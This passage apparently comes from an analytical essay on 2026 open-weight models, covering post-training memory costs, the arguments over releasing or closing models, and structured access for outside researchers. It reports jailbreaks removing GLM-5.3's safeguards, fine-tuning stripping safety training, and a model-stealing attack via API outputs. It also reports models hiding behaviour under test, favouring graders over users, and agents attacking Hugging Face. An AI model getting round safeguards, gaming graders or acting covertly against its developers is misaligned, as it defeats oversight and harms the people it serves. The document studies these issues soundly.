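Even in late 2026, new work on training methods mostly used small models, in large part because larger ones need more memory to train. Dutulescu and colleagues tested GAW-PO on Olmo 3 7B. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both about two years old or older.

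A common way of training all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. DPO's reference model adds 2 bytes per weight if it stays in memory. The table applies these assumptions to an 8-billion-weight model and to Meta's Muse Spark Open.

| | 8 billion weights | 816 billion weights |
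|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and optimiser | 128 gigabytes | 13.1 terabytes |
| Reference model | 16 gigabytes | 1.6 terabytes |
| Total | 144 gigabytes | 14.7 terabytes |
| Processors with 80 gigabytes needed to hold it | 2 | 184 |

These figures are minimums, because they leave out activations and, for reinforcement learning, any separate copy of the model that generates answers. Four processors would have ample memory for the smaller model. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need at least 630 processors on the same assumptions. Some optimisers use less memory, but still too much for an ordinary university group to train these models.

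Memory is a bigger obstacle here than computation. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its weights for each token, so training it takes roughly five times as much computation per token as training the smaller model. But all 816 billion weights have to be in memory. The software must also divide the model among many processors, and *GLM-5* describes a good deal of engineering to do this.

Researchers can save memory by freezing the original weights and training only an adapter, a small set of added weights. At one byte per weight, the frozen part of Muse Spark Open would fit on 11 of the same processors, with some extra memory for the adapter and activations. Some universities have access to that much hardware. But an adapter restricts how the model can change, so a result obtained this way might not hold for full training.

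Small base models with known data and published checkpoints are much more useful for inventing new training methods than the largest releases. One argument for releasing large models is that some effects don't appear in small ones. Online DPO improved the public chat scores of Mistral's 8- and 14-billion-weight models but not its 3-billion-weight one. Khatri and colleagues found that removing the more precise arithmetic from ScaleRL made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model but hurt Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion of its weights at a time.

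That experiment needed a large open model, as did Composer 2 and the 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. All three came from companies or a well-funded institute. Large releases therefore support research, but few groups can currently train them, and many of those groups have commercial aims.

Smaller groups can benefit indirectly through distillation. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), for example, applied GRPO to DeepSeek's distilled Llama model with 8 billion weights. A teacher's post-training gains can also pass to its students. *Ministral 3* reports that students learned substantially more from a preference-trained teacher than from one with SFT alone, and that the advantage remained after the students' own preference training.

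On-policy distillation gives researchers another reason to want a strong model's weights. The teacher has to provide probabilities for tokens the student chose, which ordinary APIs don't return. The teacher needs no training, so a copy of Muse Spark Open at one byte per weight would take 0.8 terabytes instead of the 13.1 that full training requires. A group could then study how a small model learns from a very strong one.

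A distilled model is an imperfect substitute for its teacher because it may copy the teacher's answers without having developed the same internal mechanisms, and it can't show how the teacher would respond to further training. Researchers can also train large models through hosted services, which rent out the hardware and manage the models on it. One such service, Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, comes with worked examples of on-policy distillation, including some with several teachers. These services reduce the need to own a cluster, but researchers still have to pay for the computing.

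If a developer released small base models and distilled versions but kept its largest model closed, most current academic work on training methods could continue. However, outsiders could no longer check whether their findings hold for the largest model.

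## The arguments over keeping the most capable models closed

Whether a developer releases its largest model affects more than outside research. Most of the public dispute concerns crime, national security, competition and money. The dispute intensified during 2026, as open-weight models became good at breaking into software.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, made an early systematic case for closure. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that for some models likely to appear in the near future, the risks of release would outweigh the benefits, at least at first. The case needs three premises: a developer can't take back a release, anyone with the weights can undo the model's safeguards, and some models will have skills that people could misuse to do serious damage. The first two were already true of every open-weight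 model in 2023, including harmless ones. The third was a forecast, and much of the later dispute is about whether it has come true.

### Recall and monitoring

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can check requests for signs of crime, suspend a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can't do any of these things with a copy on someone else's computer.

Outsiders often learn what a model can do only after its release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation completed its assessment on 8 July (CAISI, 2026). If the centre had found an intolerable capability, copies of the model would already have been in circulation for 22 days. Moonshot, by contrast, offered Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights later, by 27 July. This gave British and American government testers time for *UK AISI / CAISI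 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting release, acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by 3 August.

Their side can fairly reply that withdrawing a model affects only the people who were getting it from its developer. On 12 June 2026, the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The order covered even Anthropic employees who were not US citizens, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, and South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described the restrictions as an opening for Chinese competitors. Four days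 after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which cost roughly half as much to run as leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

A developer can quickly cut off its customers, but they can switch to another model, though usually a weaker one. Withholding a model is therefore useful for roughly as long as it takes an open model to catch up. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and that an open model of similar ability had arrived about five months later. Five months is a useful head start, but a vulnerability remains dangerous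 until someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix.

### The tests of GLM-5.3

Anyone with a model's weights can alter the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. For most models this does society little harm, because their help is of little use to a criminal. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, is the best current evidence that some open models are exceptions.

In the main tests, the model had to write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to gain unauthorised access. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) gives the detailed results. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports separate tests by the security company Irregular.

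| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine (Anthropic) | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of a program (Anthropic) | 4 of 100 tasks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: none |
| Multi-stage attacks completed at least once (Irregular) | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a separate, slightly different test |

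The difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be due to chance, so GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview effectively tied on the first test. Four successes in 100 is few, but an attacker can try many targets and needs to succeed against only one. In another of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was given public information about two known browser flaws and combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

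Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the offensive tasks Irregular gave it. Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious requests and added systems to screen them, according to Baptista and Chen, but someone running a private copy has no reason to keep the screening.

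Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. A customer who reads that an open model has poor safeguards may keep paying for Claude. The comparison of safeguards also favours any company that controls the servers, because it can place filters around the model that users can't remove.

However, other testers support the main conclusion. CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, so it isn't neutral either, but its estimate that the model is about four months behind leading American systems is hardly alarmist. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a larger lag for the same model.

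Fasano and colleagues also concede that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. An article on the site traeai says the model could give companies a cheaper way to find flaws in their own systems. Z.ai released the model alongside OpenVuln, a service that uses it to scan collections of code.

The third premise of Seger and colleagues' 2023 argument therefore looks much stronger for cyberattacks now than it did then. But all these tests took place in controlled environments. They show what a model can do for an attacker, but they can't measure how many more attacks succeed because of it.

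### Attackers and defenders

The July letter argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. This argument is most plausible in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw is useful to both sides. A program's owner has its source code and can search it before anyone else, but has to find and fix nearly every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one that remains.

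Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, he argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and delivering a vaccine takes years even in the best case.

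Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions, but it could settle only part of them. A test can measure whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous task. The balance between attack and defence also depends on how quickly hospitals update their computers and how fast factories can make a vaccine, which nobody can measure by questioning a model.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a different case for not restricting open models for now. Alexander expects criminals to misuse them, but he expects early incidents to be limited, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and governments react strongly once harm has occurred. He notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism incidents is zero. He thinks campaigning for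 restrictions in advance would use up political support that people worried about AI need for other purposes.

Alexander himself points out the main weakness of waiting for a warning, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that a large incident may come without a smaller one first. Waiting also works much better for products that can be withdrawn than for open models. A ban after the first serious attack would stop new releases but leave the model used in that attack, and every other model already released, in circulation.

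### Better training for weights already released

A test at release measures what a model can do at that point. If further training can make the same weights more capable, the test understates what the release will eventually make possible. Public research on post-training adds to this problem because it improves the methods available to everyone who has a copy of the weights.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). GLM-5.2 failed all of Anthropic's tasks on taking control of a program, while GLM-5.3 completed four, so the improvement must come from what Z.ai did after finishing the base model. Other companies can do this kind of work too, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 from Moonshot's weights. Alexander's remark that people can use today's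 open-weight models but not improve them is therefore too strong.

The reply is that few people can do what Z.ai did. Training all the weights of a model this size with DPO takes at least 158 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Z.ai also had thousands of private training environments. Someone with a formula from a published paper would still need both. A small criminal group could probably manage only cheaper changes. A government or a large company could go much further, and some of them could train a strong model anyway.

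Anyone assessing a release should therefore test the model again after some additional training and leave a margin for better methods. The argument is a weaker reason to suppress the methods themselves, because DPO and GRPO improve ordinary assistants as well as harmful ones, and researchers can't check a secret method for errors. Supporters of open research should still count this risk as a real drawback of their work, particularly when a method is meant for long tasks in which a model acts without supervision.

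### Revenue and secrets

Releasing weights lets other companies sell the same model without paying to train it. Competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of the hardware, so the developer may not recover what it spent on training.

Releasing a model's weights also exposes its developer's secrets to competitors, who can read the architecture from the weights and use the model as a teacher for their own, including by on-policy distillation. Amodei argues that large-scale distillation already brings Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, even though the leading American models are closed. Releasing the weights would make the copying easier.

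Some of what a developer loses by releasing its weights benefits everyone else. The July letter's signatories argue that open weights lower prices by creating competition among developers, chip makers and hosting companies, and Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition in at least some markets. The weights also leave out much of the training recipe. Some developers can release models profitably because they earn money elsewhere or, like Moonshot, require large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement.

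Lost revenue is a good reason for a company to keep its own model closed. It would be a reason for a government to stop other companies from releasing theirs only if free models made it impossible to pay for new ones, and in 2026 companies were still training and releasing very large models.

The two camps are closer on distillation than on the rest of their dispute. The signatories defend it as a widely used technique and want targeted legal and commercial rules against unlawful copying. Amodei says he supports the same kind of rules. They differ over what counts as unlawful and how strictly to enforce the rules. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) found the defence of distillation the only surprising part of the letter.

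### Judging risk at the margin

Many arguments against a release list the harmful things a model can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that this is the wrong measure, because criminals already have search engines, existing software and other models. What counts is the marginal risk, the harm that the release adds. They proposed six steps for estimating it, which apply to GLM-5.3 as follows:

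1. **Identify the threat.** Attackers use the model to find flaws and write exploits.
2. **Estimate the risk without the release.** Skilled attackers could already do this by hand, and GLM-5.2 was available. SecureWorld's headline had GLM-5.2 matching Mythos at finding flaws, though turning a flaw into an exploit is harder.
3. **Consider existing defences.** Software companies issue fixes, and Anthropic's partners had a head start of some months.
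4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** GLM-5.3 did better than GLM-5.2 in Anthropic's tests and better than any open model that Irregular had tested.
5. **Ask how easily defenders can respond.** They can use the same model, but many organisations are slow to install fixes.
6. **State the uncertainties.** The largest is how many attackers lacked only the skill that the model supplies.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low at the time. Under their own method, the evidence from GLM-5.3 is a reason to revise that judgement.

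The estimated harm from releasing a model depends heavily on what the release is compared with. In an invented example, attackers using existing tools make 1,000 attempts a year and 5 per cent succeed, for 50 successful attacks. After a release, they make 1,500 attempts and 8 per cent succeed, for 120. The release seems to add 70 successful attacks a year. If defenders use the same model to cut the success rate to 6 per cent, the total is 90 and the release adds 40. If another developer would have released an equally capable model four months later, this release accounts for only four months of those additional attacks, or about 13.

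The last step needs the most care. If every developer expects someone else to release a similar model soon, each can call its own contribution small, and the prediction comes true because they all act on it. Small increases in risk can also add up. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases that each add 5 attacks a year would all pass a limit of 10 added attacks a year per release, although together they add 50. Marginal risk is the right way to judge a single release, but a government also needs to watch the total.

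### Scrutiny by outsiders

Supporters of release argue that a closed model can fail in ways that only its developer can see, and that a large community will find more faults than one company's staff. The signatories of the July letter compare this with open-source software, where many people can inspect the code.

Research on open models gives the claim some support. Xiao and Aranguri found training pairs in OLMo 2's data that rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and Razin and colleagues showed that DPO meant to strengthen refusals could weaken them. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 to see whether weakening its refusals would damage its other abilities, and that the altered model kept most of them. They could not have done this to a competitor's closed model.

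But the comparison with software fails once someone has found a fault. When programmers fix a flaw in a web server, its owner installs the new version and becomes safer. If researchers find that a model will help with an attack, however, the dangerous copy is the attacker's, and the attacker has no reason to replace it. Publishing the finding helps developers train the next model and helps honest users choose a better one, but it doesn't affect the copies attackers already have.

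Much of the useful scrutiny also required training data and intermediate checkpoints, which Z.ai and most other developers of large models don't publish. Amodei disputes the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. On present evidence, he is right that releasing a large model's final weights doesn't guarantee this. Small, fully documented models have a better record, since researchers have learned things about safety training from them that should also help developers of closed models.

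### Concentration of power

If AI becomes essential to most work, a few companies that control the best models will have great influence over what everyone else can do. The July letter's signatories warn of single points of failure and of customers who can't leave a supplier. Alexander makes the political version of this argument, that a person who runs an open-weight model owns it, while the customer of a closed one can use it only as long as the company allows and under the company's rules.

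The suspension of Fable 5 illustrates the concern. A single government order led one company to withdraw a model used around the world. Whatever the merits of the order, users in other countries had no say in it, and nobody could have withdrawn a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 in the same way.

Open weights reduce this dependence less than they appear to, because the largest models need expensive hardware and most people will use them through a hosting company. Being able to choose between hosts is better than having a single supplier, but much of the power then passes to the companies that own the processors. Several of these companies signed the letter.

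Amodei's greatest fear is also about power. He worries that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them to gain military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks open weights have little to do with this risk. The most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. Releasing American weights would not prevent that and might help such a government catch up. He therefore favours stricter controls on chip sales to China.

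### Foreign models that remain available

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are Chinese models that people can download whatever American companies do. Critics of restrictions therefore conclude that closing American models would deprive lawful users without stopping criminals. SecureWorld attributes one version of this argument to the security researcher Niels Provos and to Saif Khan, who used to work on US export controls. They say that restricting American models, with no plan for comparable foreign ones, hands the distribution of open models to Beijing.

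A commentary in Lawfare goes further and argues that attempts to keep dangerous models from criminals cannot succeed. It recommends that governments prepare, mainly by improving the security of public and private systems, for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

The argument works well against a ban on using Chinese models in the United States. Amodei accepts this, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses and a ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition. The argument is much less persuasive as a reason to release the strongest American models. As of autumn 2026, these were still some months ahead on cyber skills, so releasing them would give attackers capabilities they could not get from Chinese models. Better security is worth having whether or not the models are released, and a delay of several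 months gives people time to work on it.

Chinese developers have also shown concern about the danger. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying a release. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China against biological weapons is possible, since China would suffer from them too. The two-week delay is a modest precedent, but it counts against the assumption that restraint by one side will always be pointless.

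### Positions in the second half of 2026

The July letter responded to reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026), and wrote that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity. The signatories ask for more computing power for researchers and start-ups, shared datasets and testing tools, and no premature restrictions on open models.

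| Organisation | Stated position | Practice and interests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Against a ban; wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed | Sells access to closed models |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter after its first publication | Keeps its strongest models closed |
| Meta | Signed | Released Muse Spark Open in October |
| Nvidia | Signed; Huang campaigned against a ban | Sells the processors that run open and closed models; releases Nemotron |
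| Microsoft, Google and Amazon | Signed | Rent out computing power, on which customers can run open models |
| Interconnects AI, Nathan Lambert's publication | Signed | Lambert builds and campaigns for American open models |

A company with closed models gives up very little by signing the letter, which doesn't commit signatories to releasing anything. OpenAI and Google can support other people's freedom to publish weights while keeping their best systems on their own servers. Many smaller signatories depend on open models more directly. Some host them for customers, and Goodfire sells tools for studying a model's internals, which work best with access to the weights. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the number of signatures is better evidence of who would profit from open weights than of how safe open weights are.

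Anthropic's position is less restrictive than some of its critics suggested. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He denies that he wants to protect the company from competition. But if strong open models soon routinely have dangerous cyber skills, a test that blocks dangerous releases could keep nearly all of them closed. Alexander reasonably complains that Anthropic left this unclear, because Amodei says what he wants to test for but not what result should stop a release. Amodei accepts that better training methods may make open models safer, and cites work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

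AI safety organisations have mostly stayed out of the dispute, according to Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten. He knew of none that had made opposition to open weights central to its campaigning, though he admitted he might have missed some. He said a few had proposed policies that would rule out open weights as a side effect. This is an informed writer's impression, and the organisations' own statements would be better evidence.

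The US government had not openly asked for a full ban when Alexander wrote in August, and Meta, Moonshot and Amazon all released large models later that year.

### What the research argument justifies

Most of the July letter's case for release concerns competition, control and national strength. The argument from post-training research is that outsiders need weights to invent and test training methods, and that their results improve models for everyone. If that were the only reason to release models, developers would publish a different set than they do now.

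Ideally, developers would start with small base models and publish the training data, code and checkpoints with them. Olmo 3 is close to this ideal. Very large finished assistants with undisclosed training attract the most attention but are far from it.

Outside research is a real but narrow reason to release the weights of the most capable models. Researchers would need them mainly to check whether findings hold at that scale. The few groups able to do this are easy to identify, so limited access might meet much of the need. Research also gives little reason to release a model's most dangerous skills, since comparing DPO with SimPO, for example, doesn't require a model that can break into a company's network.

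Research and safety conflict less than the public dispute suggests. Amodei writes favourably of industry proposals for mandatory testing that would exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups. Such a rule would exempt nearly all the base models used in post-training research.

The research argument for open weights mostly does not conflict with the case for closure at present, but it may as smaller models become more capable. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion weights, fewer than half as many as the full model, and that Z.ai released it under the permissive MIT licence. The smaller model still turned two published browser flaws into a working exploit. If distillation and better training keep moving such skills into smaller models, a model small enough for a university to train may eventually be capable enough that a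 safety test would stop its developer from releasing it.

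## Arrangements between full release and full closure

If a safety test ever leads a developer to withhold a model small enough for a university to run, outside researchers will need another way to experiment on it. Some existing arrangements let them work on a model that stays on the developer's servers, while others release the model with conditions. These arrangements differ in which post-training experiments they allow and which risks remain.

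### Fine-tuning through an API

OpenAI is shutting down its service for training closed models, the best known of its kind. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and can use the models they have trained until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

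The service's three training methods are supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For DPO, customers upload preference pairs and can set the batch size, the number of passes through the data, the learning rate multiplier and β, which can range from 0 to 2 according to OpenAI's DPO guide. For reinforcement learning, customers supply a grader that scores the model's answers. OpenAI first offered reinforcement learning widely on its o4-mini reasoning model, as McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*.

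These controls are enough for experiments on data. A researcher can train several copies of GPT-4.1 on different preference pairs and compare their answers. The service also saves usable checkpoints during a job, according to OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, so the researcher can check when a behaviour appeared. But the guide lists only three models for DPO, all finished assistants from the GPT-4.1 family, and OpenAI has not disclosed their earlier preference training.

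Customers can't write a new loss function. They also couldn't detect likelihood displacement from a graph of the existing loss; they would need the log-probability of each answer.

OpenAI keeps the weights, so it can inspect a fine-tuned model and withdraw it. It tests each one in 13 categories, such as illicit advice and violence, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. These checks address a real risk. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But the checks could also block research that deliberately makes a model misbehave, such as work on emergent misalignment.

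Also, outside researchers can repeat experiments done through the service only until OpenAI retires the models. The company scheduled the fine-tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October 2026.

### Deeper access for researchers and auditors

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) compared the access that outside research needs with what developers offered. It proposed research APIs that would give approved researchers more access than ordinary customers get. These APIs are a form of structured access, in which a developer allows chosen kinds of research without handing over the weights.

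Developers have reason to be careful even about sharing token probabilities. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used API outputs to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. That layer turns the hidden vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the hidden vector has 2,048 numbers, every list of scores is a combination of the same 2,048 basic lists, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects enough lists can work out the length of the hidden vector and then the layer itself, apart from a change of coordinates. The attack did not recover the rest of the network, so it supports limiting such access to approved researchers more than refusing it altogether.

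Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made a stronger demand in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that safety auditors get white-box access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, and finds a failure only by trying an input that causes it. With white-box access, the auditor can also use gradients to search for such inputs, examine activations and fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that safety training has hidden but not removed, as DPO did with GPT-2's ability to produce toxic text.

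They also asked for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. Post-training research needs this at least as much as auditing does. Xiao and Aranguri could trace harmful answers to particular preference pairs only because they had the pairs as well as the weights.

A developer can give outsiders white-box access without sending them its weights. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could run their methods through an interface on the developer's servers and receive only the results, or work on site under security rules and contracts. These are sensible precautions against theft, but each new method may need approval or new software. Inventing a training method also takes many more runs than auditing one model, and for a very large model, somebody would have to pay for hundreds of processors for each run.

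### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The most ambitious arrangement began in September 2026, when Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access inside the company and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wanted such access. Outsiders had often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a model may already have done damage while running inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Safety also depends on the company's own monitoring, which outsiders can't assess by testing the model alone. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

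On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had started to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

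Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture off limits. Since anyone with a model's weights can read its architecture from them, METR presumably works through Anthropic's tools rather than with the weights directly. Anthropic also says training information is too sensitive to publish, so other researchers may learn little from METR's reports about how Anthropic trains its models, even if the reports describe risks in detail.

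OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. It said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the assessors' own announcements describe the tasks:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to work covertly against their developers, using selected checkpoints and training data.
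- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can sample answers from its checkpoints.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the models' internals to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to check alignment after post-training.

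Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Safety researchers make the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and the limits Transluce describes support it.

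Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Apollo's terms do restrict its reporting. It can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The assessors' independence also varies. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, whereas The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to Mowshowitz.

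This kind of access can still produce new knowledge about post-training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work in which Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. A customer with ordinary API access could not have followed that change through training. But outsiders can't repeat the experiment, and a university group that wants to test a new loss function has no obvious way to apply for similar access.

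The table compares three arrangements by the operations a post-training experiment needs. The middle column describes a proposal, and the last column describes the tasks OpenAI has announced.

| Operation | OpenAI's fine-tuning API | White-box audit | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the probability of a chosen answer | No | Yes | Depends on the agreement |
| Train with a new loss | No | Possible, since auditors can fine-tune | Not an announced task |
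| Choose the starting checkpoint | Finished assistants only | Those the developer provides | Selected checkpoints, for testing |
| Test the model during training | Checkpoints from the customer's own job | If the developer provides checkpoints | Yes, for METR and Apollo |
| Examine activations | No | Yes | Yes, for Goodfire |
| Let others repeat the work | Until OpenAI retires the model | With the developer's permission | With OpenAI's permission |

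The biggest gap for post-training research is in the second row. Outsiders can study what OpenAI's training did to the model, but the announced programme does not let them train the same model with a different method.

### Shared hardware for open models

Hosted services for open-weight models come closer to meeting that need, because the company that runs the hardware has no secret weights to protect. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker lets researchers write their own losses while the company manages the processors. A researcher can do this without handling the model, because many losses depend on it only through the log-probabilities of tokens. If ℓ_t is the log-probability of token *t*, the gradient of such a loss *L* is

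∇*L* = Σ_t (∂*L*/∂ℓ_t) ∇ℓ_t

Tinker sends the log-probabilities to the researcher's computer, which calculates ∂*L*/∂ℓ_t, one number per token. Tinker's processors then do the heavy computation, calculating the gradients ∇ℓ_t and updating the model. In the worked example of DPO, with β at 0.1 and log-ratios of +2 and −1, ∂*L*/∂ℓ_t is −0.043 for every token of the preferred answer and +0.043 for every token of the rejected one.

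GAW-PO's training stage would need only different numbers for the rejected tokens, so a service like this could run it. The service could not as easily produce the multipliers, which come from comparing the gradients of individual tokens, so a researcher would have to calculate them on a separate copy of the model. Tinker also trains an adapter rather than all of the weights, so its results may differ from those of full training.

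The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, is for researchers who study models' internals. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, for example to record the activations in one layer and replace them with others. The software sends the experiment to a server that already has the model in memory, and the server returns the results. Many researchers can share one copy of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, so they don't each need the 11 processors, with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, that it takes to hold the model at two bytes per weight. Because they share the copy, the system is much better suited to examining a model than to retraining all of its weights.

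Hosting adds some risk because it removes part of the hardware barrier that stops a small criminal group from retraining a large model. But the host can see the training data and refuse a customer, which nobody can do when the model runs on private machines. For models that are already public, the benefits of shared hardware seem to outweigh the risk. It can't help with a model whose developer won't give the host the weights.

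### Delays, weaker models and licences

A developer that intends to release weights can delay the release. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 hardly hindered researchers, but the US government had needed more than two weeks after GLM-5.2's release to finish its assessment. A delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time to fix vulnerable software or if a bad assessment result can still stop the release.

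Another option is to release a weaker model and keep the strongest one closed. In the autumn of 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open and kept Muse Wonder closed. This gives outsiders a model to study without giving attackers the developer's best system. But most universities can't train a model as large as Muse Spark Open, so a small base model would help them more.

Licences do little against criminals, who can ignore them. They mainly affect companies and researchers who want to publish what they make. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, forbade using the model's answers to improve other language models. That would have ruled out using Llama 3 to write answers or preference labels for a Qwen or Olmo model. Meta dropped this restriction with Llama 3.1, subject to conditions such as its naming rule. A revenue threshold like Kimi K3's is much less of a problem for research because it applies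 to businesses that host the model.

### Testing the worst case before release

Before OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate what attackers could turn them into. The models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

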